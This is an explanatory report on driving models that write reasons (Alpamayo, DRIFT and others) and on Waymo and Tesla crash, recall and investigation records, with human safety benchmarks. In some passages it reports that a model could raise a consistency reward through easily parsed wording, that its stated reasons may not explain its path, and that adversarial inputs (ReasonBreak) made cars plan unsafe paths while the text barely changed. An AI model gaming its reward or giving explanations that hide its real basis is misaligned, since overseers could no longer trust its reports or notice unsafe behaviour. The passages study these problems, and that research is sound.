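(448 ÷ 28) × (280 ÷ 28) = 160 tokens

By default, Alpamayo 1 uses four frames from each of four cameras, which would come to 2,560 image tokens at this resolution.

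A language model then writes a reason, one token at a time, for example, that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. Each new token depends on the images, the car's motion and the words so far. Finally, a smaller network called the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one pair for each tenth of a second. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these pairs into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

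The action expert uses the language model's internal record of the images, the car's motion and the written reason. It can therefore base the path on the images and largely ignore the reason.

The reasons in the training data are also reconstructions. NVIDIA's labellers look at the two seconds before a driver's decision and list what might have influenced it. They then watch what the car did, choose the decision from a fixed list, and write a short explanation. People do some of this work, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5 do much of the rest. The procedure avoids a common mistake in older datasets, whose explanations sometimes cited events that happened after the decision. Because nobody asks the driver, Alpamayo learns to write what an observer would consider a good reason.

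### Plausible answers without a usable image

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether language models' answers about road scenes depend on the images. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-and-answer pairs covering perception, prediction, planning and explanations of the car's behaviour. They asked the questions with clear images, with 15 kinds of degraded image, and with text alone.

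The models often gave plausible answers even when the image did not properly support them. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) points to one reason. In a set of multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour, the right answer was "Going Straight" about 78.6% of the time, so a model that always gave this answer would get that score without using any images. The blind planners did well in much the same way on nuScenes, the dataset that also supplied the scenes for these questions.

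In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Mammen, Mammen and colleagues also tested whether models become less confident when images are less clear. They asked five models, including Alpamayo 1.5, four sets of questions about driving scenes, then repeated the questions after adding artificial glare, fog, motion blur or lens dirt to the images.

On 1,000 questions based on the French driving theory test, no model lost more than 2.2 percentage points of accuracy, perhaps because general driving knowledge is enough to answer many of them. Accuracy fell more on 1,117 questions about what was in the scene, such as how many objects of a certain kind it contained. The table shows these results for clear images and for glare. The confidence gap is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

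| Model | Accuracy, clear | Accuracy, glare | Confidence gap, clear | Confidence gap, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 19.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 44.5% | 37.2% | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.1% | 29.5% | 49.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemma4 | 38.0% | 29.8% | 54.7 | 63.3 |
| DriveFusionQA | 35.3% | 36.4% | 23.8 | 22.0 |

Qwen3.5 shows the danger most clearly. It gave almost a third fewer correct answers in glare than on clear images. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence barely changed, from about 92% on clear images (42.1 + 49.5) to 93% in glare (29.5 + 63.4).

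Alpamayo 1.5 did better on both measures, although dirt on the lens reduced its accuracy to 43.6%. But its uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. Mammen and colleagues found that, on clear images, its uncertainty score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one only 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This weakens the case for runtime alarms that rely on such a score.

A method that emphasises the parts of an image a model already treats as relevant raised Alpamayo's accuracy on clear images by 7.4 points on the theory questions and 8.0 points on the scene questions, so the unmodified model was probably making poor use of what was in the image. The method lowered Alpamayo's accuracy by 4.1 points on a set of questions about distances and movement.

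Neither study tested driving, so they are better evidence about how far to trust a model's text than about how safely it drives. A model may miscount parked cars and still steer safely past them. Alpamayo's action expert has its own access to the image information, so a wrong answer in text need not lead to a wrong path.

### When the reason and the path disagree

The *Alpamayo-R1* report acknowledges that a model trained only to imitate written reasons may name causes that aren't in the scene, or act differently from what it writes. In one example, the text correctly described stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the planned path had the car stop halfway and stay there.

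To measure such mismatches, NVIDIA's researchers convert each path into simple manoeuvres, such as slowing gently or steering left. A program extracts the intended manoeuvre from the written reason and compares the two. The pair scores 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't interpret the text. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on a small version of the model, with different combinations of rewards:

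| Training | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Reason matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| Reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

When the model was trained only by imitation, its stated reason disagreed with its driving path in more than a third of cases. Rewarding good reasoning improved the explanations but made these mismatches more common, so the version with the most convincing explanations followed them least. Adding a reward for consistency between the reason and the path reduced the mismatches to 15% of cases.

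Part of this improvement may come from the way NVIDIA measured it. The consistency score was also the reward, so the model could raise it by writing in phrases that the program interprets easily. The reasoning grade has the same problem, because the same AI grader produced both the reward and the reported result. But the average error of the path also fell, from 2.12 to 1.92 metres, which suggests that training for consistency changed more than the wording.

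Consistency alone did little to improve safety. Close encounters with other road users rose slightly when the researchers added the consistency reward, and fell substantially only when they penalised unsafe paths directly. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, for instance if it writes that the road is clear and then accelerates into a stopped truck.

The score also doesn't measure whether the stated reason caused the car's planned path. Suppose the model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, and the path slows down. NVIDIA's program counts this as a match even if the path slowed only because the car was already braking, which is another case of the copycat problem. The explanation would look just as good when the car wasn't already braking and the pedestrian was in danger.

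To find out whether a model's path depends on its written reason, researchers have to change the reason, keep the images the same, and see whether the path changes. Nguyen and colleagues ran tests of this kind and found that the text clearly affected how Alpamayo 1.5 drove, but shuffling ORION's words into nonsense made almost no difference to its driving. A sensible written reason is therefore weak evidence of why a car did something, but an obviously wrong one is more useful because it can warn of a problem.

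The gap between reason and path also matters if someone deliberately deceives the car. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading inputs could make Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 plan unsafe paths. In closed-loop simulation, up to 72% of attempts pushed the car substantially further off course than its normal error, and collisions increased. Reinforcement learning made Alpamayo 1.5 more robust in normal use but could worsen the consequences of a successful attack.

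Changes in the written reason were only weakly related to changes in the path. The reason sometimes changed without affecting how the car drove. The path also sometimes changed a great deal while the reason stayed nearly the same, so a person monitoring the text would have had little warning. Simple filtering of the inputs greatly reduced the problem, which suggests developers can prevent at least this kind of deception fairly easily.

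### Correct answers that arrive too late

Generating a written reason slows a driving model down. On a powerful workstation chip, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to get from images to a path, including 70 milliseconds to write a 40-token reason. The same design without a reason took 29 milliseconds. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second (67 mph) travels about 2 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds.

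Guo and Su (2026), in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles*, write that a car's control loop has to finish within roughly 20 to 100 milliseconds, but a vision-language model on typical onboard hardware takes 500 to 2,000. At motorway speed, the car travels between 15 and 60 metres in that time, relying on old information. If a trailer overturns ahead, even a perfect explanation of what to do may arrive too late for braking to help. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, add that slow safety checks can cause the same problem.

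Alpamayo 2 Edge is much faster, taking 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's in-car computer. This is still outside Guo and Su's range, but each path covers several seconds, so the car can follow the last one while the model computes the next. The delay mainly affects how soon the car responds to something new, and most human drivers take much longer than 190 milliseconds to react.

Edge saves time by writing a reason only when it needs one. Guo and Su describe a similar model, DualDriveVLA, which uses its language model in only about 15% of scenarios. It scored 91.0 on NAVSIM, compared with 92.1 for a version that always ran both of its systems.

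This is a sensible compromise for scenes that look difficult, but a confident error might never trigger the language model, because the scene looks easy when the fast network misses a stopped truck.

### Whether language helps in rare scenes

A driving model doesn't need language to get good results. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a model with 68 million parameters that uses only a front camera and produces no text. Its developers trained it in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public data. To discourage copycat driving, they withheld the car's speed until the network had learned to interpret images. In AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, the model scored higher than NVIDIA's own Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which are roughly 150 times larger and were trained on 80,000 hours of data.

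Making the language model bigger hasn't clearly helped. NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim score of 1.50 ± 0.13 for the larger Alpamayo 2 Super and 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, and these ranges overlap. On difficult recorded scenes, the average error of their paths was almost identical, at 0.911 and 0.916 metres.

But the models in these comparisons differ in many ways besides their use of language. *Alpamayo-R1* isolates the effect of language better, because it compares otherwise similar models trained on the same clips, with and without written reasons. In ordinary scenes, the reasons reduced the path error by 4.8%, from 0.834 to 0.794 metres. In difficult scenes, where supporters of language models expect the most benefit, they reduced it by nearly 13%, from 0.994 to 0.868 metres.

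About half of that larger improvement didn't require reasons. A model that only named its manoeuvres before planning the path had an error of 0.928 metres. The test was also generous, because each model proposed six paths and NVIDIA counted only the one closest to the human driver's, while a real car has to choose one path without knowing which is best.

In 75 difficult closed-loop scenes, the model with reasons left the road in 11% (about 8 scenes) and the model without them in 17% (about 13). This difference is encouraging but could partly be chance. Close encounters occurred in 3% of scenes with reasons and 4% without, a difference of about one scene. When NVIDIA excluded encounters that weren't the car's fault, the two models' overall scores were nearly the same, at 0.87 and 0.86.

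*DRIFT* (Aghajanzadeh, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared the same planner with its language model on and off. The network has only 255 million parameters, and a small module imitates the language model's output when it is off. On Bench2Drive's staged hazards, the driving score was 95.97 out of 100 with the language model off and 97.03 with it on. With it on, the car succeeded on 89.4% of routes, compared with the highest rate of 73.7% in Yang and colleagues' survey. Most of that lead can't be due to language, because a model without language, trained on the same driving data, succeeded on about 87%. The remaining gain is small, but it came without the long delays of a large language model.

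## What the crash and defect records show

Crash reports and recalls are more direct evidence than simulations of how often a driving model will fail on real roads, but each company's record measures something different. Waymo's cars have no driver, so its record reflects a whole driverless system, including lidar, radar, detailed maps, a safety checker and remote assistants. Tesla's customers have to watch the road, so their record reflects a driving model together with a human, who may prevent some crashes and cause others. Tesla's robotaxis come closest to a test of a learned model alone, but those with nobody on board to supervise had driven only about 2 million miles by September 2026.

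Most of the data comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The order applies only in the United States, so the data does not cover end-to-end systems on Chinese roads. It is unclear whether China publishes comparable data.

### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, the latest date its published figures cover. The company compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

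| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo builds this benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of total mileage in the places where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a separate comparison. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

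It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a single company's fleet.

People don't report every crash to the police, and NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, which gives 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. Without the adjustment, the result would be:

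3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56 injury crashes per million miles

1 − 0.67 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 74%

The adjustment therefore explains only a small part of the difference. Waymo does not apply it to the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those rates are probably too low, if anything.

Because three serious crashes is a small number, Waymo's true rate could be higher than the count suggests. But a standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends to about nine, which would still be about 85% fewer than the benchmark. Waymo also sets aside some crashes as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the police report in time. A few of these could turn out to be serious, but it would take dozens for Waymo to match the benchmark.

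### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as people in old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a fair answer if the question is whether Waymo's cars reduce crashes, but it doesn't show that they avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, which is Koopman's requirement.

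Insurance claims help answer the objection about old cars. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered 25 million miles and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in cars from 2018 to 2021. The reduction was 92% against all cars, so the age of the cars seems to matter little. Claims also partly check Waymo's own crash reports, because people hit by its cars have a reason to file claims.

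Empty robotaxis have nobody inside to injure, which seems to explain little of the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo points out that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag crashes is about the same as the reduction in injury crashes.

The comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, and Waymo's replies don't resolve this weakness. If one of its cars braked for no reason and two vehicles behind it collided with each other, that crash wouldn't count. Waymo leaves these crashes out because police data also excludes untouched vehicles, but a car that brakes for no reason could cause them more often than a human driver would.

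Waymo's figures for rear-end crashes are also relevant to phantom braking. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 169. This 48% reduction is far smaller than the 96% reduction at intersections, and rear-end crashes make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The figures don't show which vehicle hit the other. Many of these crashes may involve inattentive drivers hitting a Waymo that was driving properly, which better software could do little to prevent.

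Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference, so it counts deaths only within broader categories. It also combines results from many software versions, which could hide a worse new version. But none of these objections comes close to explaining a reduction of 82% to 95%. On city streets, Waymo's whole system almost certainly has fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

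### Waymo's recalls, by kind of error

Crash rates are a poor measure of hallucinations that don't hurt anyone. Recall filings are more useful because the company has to describe what went wrong. Waymo usually carries out a recall by updating the software or restricting where the cars drive.

| Filed | What the cars did | Vehicles | Apparent kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still loading or unloading | 3,067 | False prediction |
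| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded road | 3,791 | Poor judgement |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Missed object or poor judgement |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and drove on despite police hand signals | 4,488 | Unclear |

The school bus recall is the best example of how an update can introduce an error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains that the cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus, misclassified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

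Waymo knew of 12 police citations but no collisions from this error, and had updated every affected car by November 17, 2025. None of these incidents raised its crash rate. They show why Koopman warns that an update can undermine the evidence from miles driven before it.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the update. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo about a letter citing 19 incidents in Austin. Koopman describes the January 2026 incident there, in which a remote assistant caused the final error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, found that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop and that the assistant wrongly answered "No" to the car's question about the bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving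 Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another incident on March 25.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* states that most reported incidents happened after Waymo finished its update. The update may have fixed the original prediction error but left other causes in place, since the January incident had a different cause. But a child crossing in front of a bus is in the same danger whatever the cause, and Waymo had at least a year of warnings about this situation.

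According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo reached deep water on a 40 mph road in April 2026, detected that the water might be impassable, and drove into it at reduced speed. This wasn't a hallucination under the definition used here, because the car had detected the hazard correctly. Waymo first used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood while it worked on a permanent fix.

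Construction zones provide better evidence of missed objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo's cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On one day in May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo says the cars in the May events may have failed to recognise the zone or may have given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard.

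Waymo's safety checker didn't keep the cars out of these zones, which fits the concern that it may miss whatever the driving model misses. Several cars made the same mistake in one day, which also supports the critics' point that a software flaw affects the whole fleet.

Waymo updated its cars and began returning to freeways in late June, but the problem came back. In November, California barred its robotaxis from freeways after three had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo filed the two recalls, which it described as standard steps in its approach to safety. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane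 problem.

Sinkewicz (2026) notes in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that the second recall concerned manual traffic control. Rivers (2026) adds in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car could fail this way because it missed the officer, misread the gesture or misjudged its importance, and the published descriptions don't give enough detail to tell which.

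Waymo's crash figures can't be used to defend its freeway driving, because the benchmark covers only city streets. For the same reason, the freeway problems don't contradict those figures.

NHTSA is also investigating a crash that may not involve hallucination. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school street at drop-off time. Even a perfect detector could not have seen the child through the SUV, so the important question is how fast the car should have been going.

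### Tesla's phantom braking, missed vehicles and red lights

NHTSA has investigated Tesla's driver assistance for errors that resemble several kinds of hallucination. The oldest investigation, into phantom braking, began after complaints rose sharply and covered about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022.

When NHTSA closed its investigation into unexpected braking in Teslas in June 2026, it had received 1,182 complaints directly and 25,731 from Tesla. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) found no collisions and noted that the timing of the problem partly matched Tesla's switch in 2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and NHTSA recorded only 19 incidents in 2025 and 3 in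 the first half of 2026.

This history shows that false objects can be common without causing crashes, at least when a driver can press the accelerator. It is weak evidence about end-to-end models because the complaints cover Autopilot (Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system), ordinary cruise control and FSD together. They also peaked about two years before Tesla released its end-to-end version of FSD. Publicity affected the number of complaints, so the later fall may exaggerate the improvement.

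The investigation into glare, dust and fog concerns FSD alone and provides clearer evidence of missed objects. It covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA upgraded it to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026. The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it in June 2024 and began work the next day on an update to the software that detects poor visibility. The update might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's own analysis.

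NHTSA was still seeking information in July. In its letter to Tesla, it asked for material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of driving with cameras alone. The document's contents aren't public, but the title suggests that somebody at Tesla thought radar helped. NHTSA also asked what Tesla means by "regressions", a term the company often uses in its internal records. In software, a regression normally means that a new version does something worse than an old one. If Tesla uses the word in that sense, Elluswamy's claim that a single network can learn from all its failures at once needs some qualification.

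The red-light and wrong-lane investigation is harder to classify. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Other drivers reported that FSD had crossed double yellow lines, turned into oncoming lanes or tried to enter a road the wrong way despite signs. The number of reports had reached 80 by December, according to EVMagz.

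Some drivers complained that the car's screen showed the wrong colour for the traffic light, which would be a false perception. But some of the cars that crashed had stopped completely at the red light before driving on, so they may have detected the signal and then responded to something else, such as traffic moving in the next lane. The screen display isn't enough to determine which happened, because the network may not base its driving on what the screen shows.

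Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. This shows that the error was repeatable and that Tesla could respond to it. Improvement at similar junctions would be better evidence of learning, but NHTSA doesn't report whether there was any.

### Fatal crashes and missing explanations

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) says Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. The federal data does not separate FSD from Autopilot, so it does not show how many of these crashes involved an end-to-end model. A rising count may also reflect more driving.

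Reporters have matched some of the federal records to individual deaths. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a New Jersey crash in which Tesla's data shows driver assistance was engaged. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another death in New Jersey, where a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) covers two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added further cases. These reports may overlap with the July total, so adding them to it could count some deaths twice.

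None of these crashes can be confidently matched to a kind of hallucination. The car that ran the stop sign may have failed to detect it, or detected it and failed to stop. The two stationary cars may have stopped for an obstacle that didn't exist, which would be the most dangerous form of phantom braking, but a driver's action or an ordinary mechanical fault could also have stopped them. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped and the details of the median crossing.

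Waymo publishes much more than Tesla. Its June 2026 report of a minor collision with a bus, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes what each vehicle did and masks only the exact date and locations. Tesla may have legitimate commercial reasons for withholding such details, but without them outsiders cannot check whether its larger models are eliminating the most serious errors.

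A report that a driving system was "engaged" may not mean that the system was controlling the car's speed. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving assistance system was engaged. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

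Both accounts could be true, since a driver can press the accelerator while the system is on. Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) noted that the technology's role, if any, was unclear. Unless the investigation contradicts Elluswamy, this crash shouldn't count as a failure of the driving model. NHTSA's visibility investigation counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before impact. This is a sensible way to find possible failures, but it doesn't establish what caused the crashes.

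### Tesla's own safety figures

Tesla claims that drivers using FSD have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen, argues that Tesla's methods understate crashes. This concern has some support. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly in the visibility investigation. NHTSA thinks some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

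People supervise FSD and can take over when it makes a mistake, so a low crash rate may be largely due to them. They may also choose to drive manually in bad weather or on difficult roads, which would make FSD look safer even if it were no better. Waymo's benchmark at least compares driving in the same areas, and its cars have no driver to take over.

Munchen's best evidence is that Teslas using driver assistance had 950 crashes in which an airbag deployed in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as in the same period a year earlier. He says crashes rose faster than miles driven, and that Tesla's safety reports also show fewer miles between collisions.

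Some of this deterioration could come from a change in where people use FSD. The share of its miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Suppose city driving has three times as many crashes per mile as highway driving. The average rate, in units of the highway rate, would then rise as follows:

0.36 × 3 + 0.64 × 1 = 1.72

0.42 × 3 + 0.58 × 1 = 1.84

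That is an increase of only 7%, so a much larger rise would need another explanation. But the federal crash counts include Autopilot, while these mileage shares cover only FSD, so dividing one by the other could be misleading. Munchen's evidence also doesn't fully support his title, because a worsening trend doesn't show that FSD is less safe than human drivers.

In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, separated into FSD, Autopilot, other assistance modes and manual driving. Outsiders could calculate a crash rate for FSD alone if Tesla supplies these figures, NHTSA publishes them, and the crash reports identify which system was in use.

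### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026. By Motorhead's count of federal reports, the cars without monitors had 24 incidents in nearly 2 million miles through September. They had three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. At least one person needed hospital treatment.

This comes to roughly 12 incidents per million miles. That rate isn't comparable to Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million, because robotaxi companies have to report even minor contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A fair comparison would need to count the same kinds of crashes on similar roads.

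Some of Tesla's robotaxi crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, so they weren't errors by the driving model. Munchen identified five, three of them since Tesla began removing its monitors. In four of the five, the robotaxi had already stopped or could not continue by itself, but Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Stopping may have been the safe choice, but the crashes still count against a service that depends on remote drivers to get its cars moving again.

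NHTSA is separately considering a petition that alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

The driverless record is also too short to show how often Tesla's system makes its worst errors. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, 2 million miles would produce:

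2 × 0.21 = 0.42 serious-injury crashes

Ordinary human drivers would therefore most likely have had no serious crash over that distance, so even a perfect record so far would not have shown that Tesla's robotaxis were safer.

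## How low the failure rate must be

Most proposals for a safety threshold start from the crash record of human drivers. That record depends on which drivers, roads and crashes are counted, and matching it may not satisfy the public or the law.

### How often human drivers crash

An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 91 million miles. In 2023 the rate was 1.26, or one death per 79 million miles, so the rate that self-driving cars have to beat fell by about 13% in two years. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, although it is usually lower at the start of the year.

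Less severe crashes are far more common. The table's 2024 figures come from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) and the National Safety Council, a nonprofit that also lists how many vehicles the crashes involved.

| Police-reported crashes, 2024 | Number | Miles driven per crash | Miles driven per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 36,297 | 91 million | 59 million |
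| Injury | 1.68 million | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |
| All | 6.18 million | 533,000 | 301,000 |

The last column is the fair comparison for a single company's fleet, for the same reason that Waymo's benchmark counts crashed vehicles. The table has no row for serious injuries, but Waymo's benchmark implies that a human-driven car in the cities where Waymo operates is in a crash with a serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles.

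Police reports also miss many crashes. Counting unreported crashes, the National Safety Council estimates a total of 13.1 million in 2024, more than twice the official number. Robotaxi companies' full crash lists include minor contact, so they are not comparable with police reports.

### Which human driver to compare with

The national average includes drunk drivers, and many people think a machine should have to beat a sober one. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 0.36 of the 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Removing those deaths gives:

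1.19 − 0.36 = 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles

Excluding drunk-driving deaths leaves 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 120 million miles. The true death rate for sober drivers is probably somewhat higher, because this subtraction removes sober people killed by drunk drivers, a danger robotaxis also face, but still counts the miles drunk drivers covered without killing anyone. Speeding played a part in 29% of deaths, but many of those crashes also involved alcohol, so the speeding and alcohol shares can't be added together.

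A death rate also depends on things other than how well the car is driven, such as seat belt use. Among people killed in passenger vehicles in 2024 whose seat belt use is known, 48% were not wearing a belt. A robotaxi that started only after everyone had buckled up would have a lower death rate than an ordinary car, even if it crashed just as often.

Death rates can depend more on the roads than on the driver. Massachusetts had 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, and New Mexico had 1.59. A fleet with a rate of 1.0 would be safer than the average driver in New Mexico but about 75% deadlier than the average driver in Massachusetts.

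City streets also have more injury crashes per mile than the country as a whole. Nationally, about 0.93 vehicles per million miles are in a police-reported injury crash, compared with about 2.56 in Waymo's benchmark before any adjustment for unreported crashes. Comparing a city robotaxi with the national average would therefore make it look almost three times worse than it should. For deaths, the same comparison may make it look better than it should, since crashes on fast rural roads are more likely to kill.

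Waymo compares its cars with the average driver on the same roads. This is the right comparison for overall harm but a poor guide to whether a particular error is acceptable, because the average includes people whose driving nobody would defend. For this reason, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue for two requirements. The system should fail no more often than humans do, and it should also eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company saying openly which risks it considers unreasonable. They admit that deciding this is the difficult part.

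### What people say they would accept

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, to measure how much risk they would accept. They randomly assigned about half to questions about human-driven cars and the rest to questions about self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept", so nobody had to come up with an acceptable number themselves.

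The share of people who accepted a risk fell steadily as the logarithm of its frequency rose, so a line fitted to each group's responses gives the risk that a given share of the group would accept. The risk that half would accept was 2.1 deaths a year per million people for human driving and 0.5 for self-driving cars. Across a range of acceptance rates, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human driving.

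This was a convenience sample from one city, and the researchers called the result "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* But Liu, Wang and Vincent later got a similar result from 549 people in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, with ratios of 5.5 for deaths, 4.0 for injuries and 3.5 for property damage.

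The ratios are more believable than the risks behind them. Half of the Korean respondents would accept no more than 10 deaths a year per million people from human driving, but the actual figure was 85. In China, the actual risk was about 90 times what half of the respondents would accept. People in both countries still use the roads, so their survey answers are a poor guide to the risk they tolerate in practice. Taken literally, the Korean answers would require self-driving cars to be 38 times as safe as existing traffic.

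Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable. Lower trust, rather than fear, accounted for the difference. If trust is the reason, people might demand less safety as they come to trust the cars, though most of these students were in their early twenties and had never driven.

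A popular explanation for why people demand so much safety from self-driving cars is that they overrate their own driving. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) tested this explanation in three studies with 4,566 Americans. In one study, the typical respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, and those who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety. In another study, the typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers.

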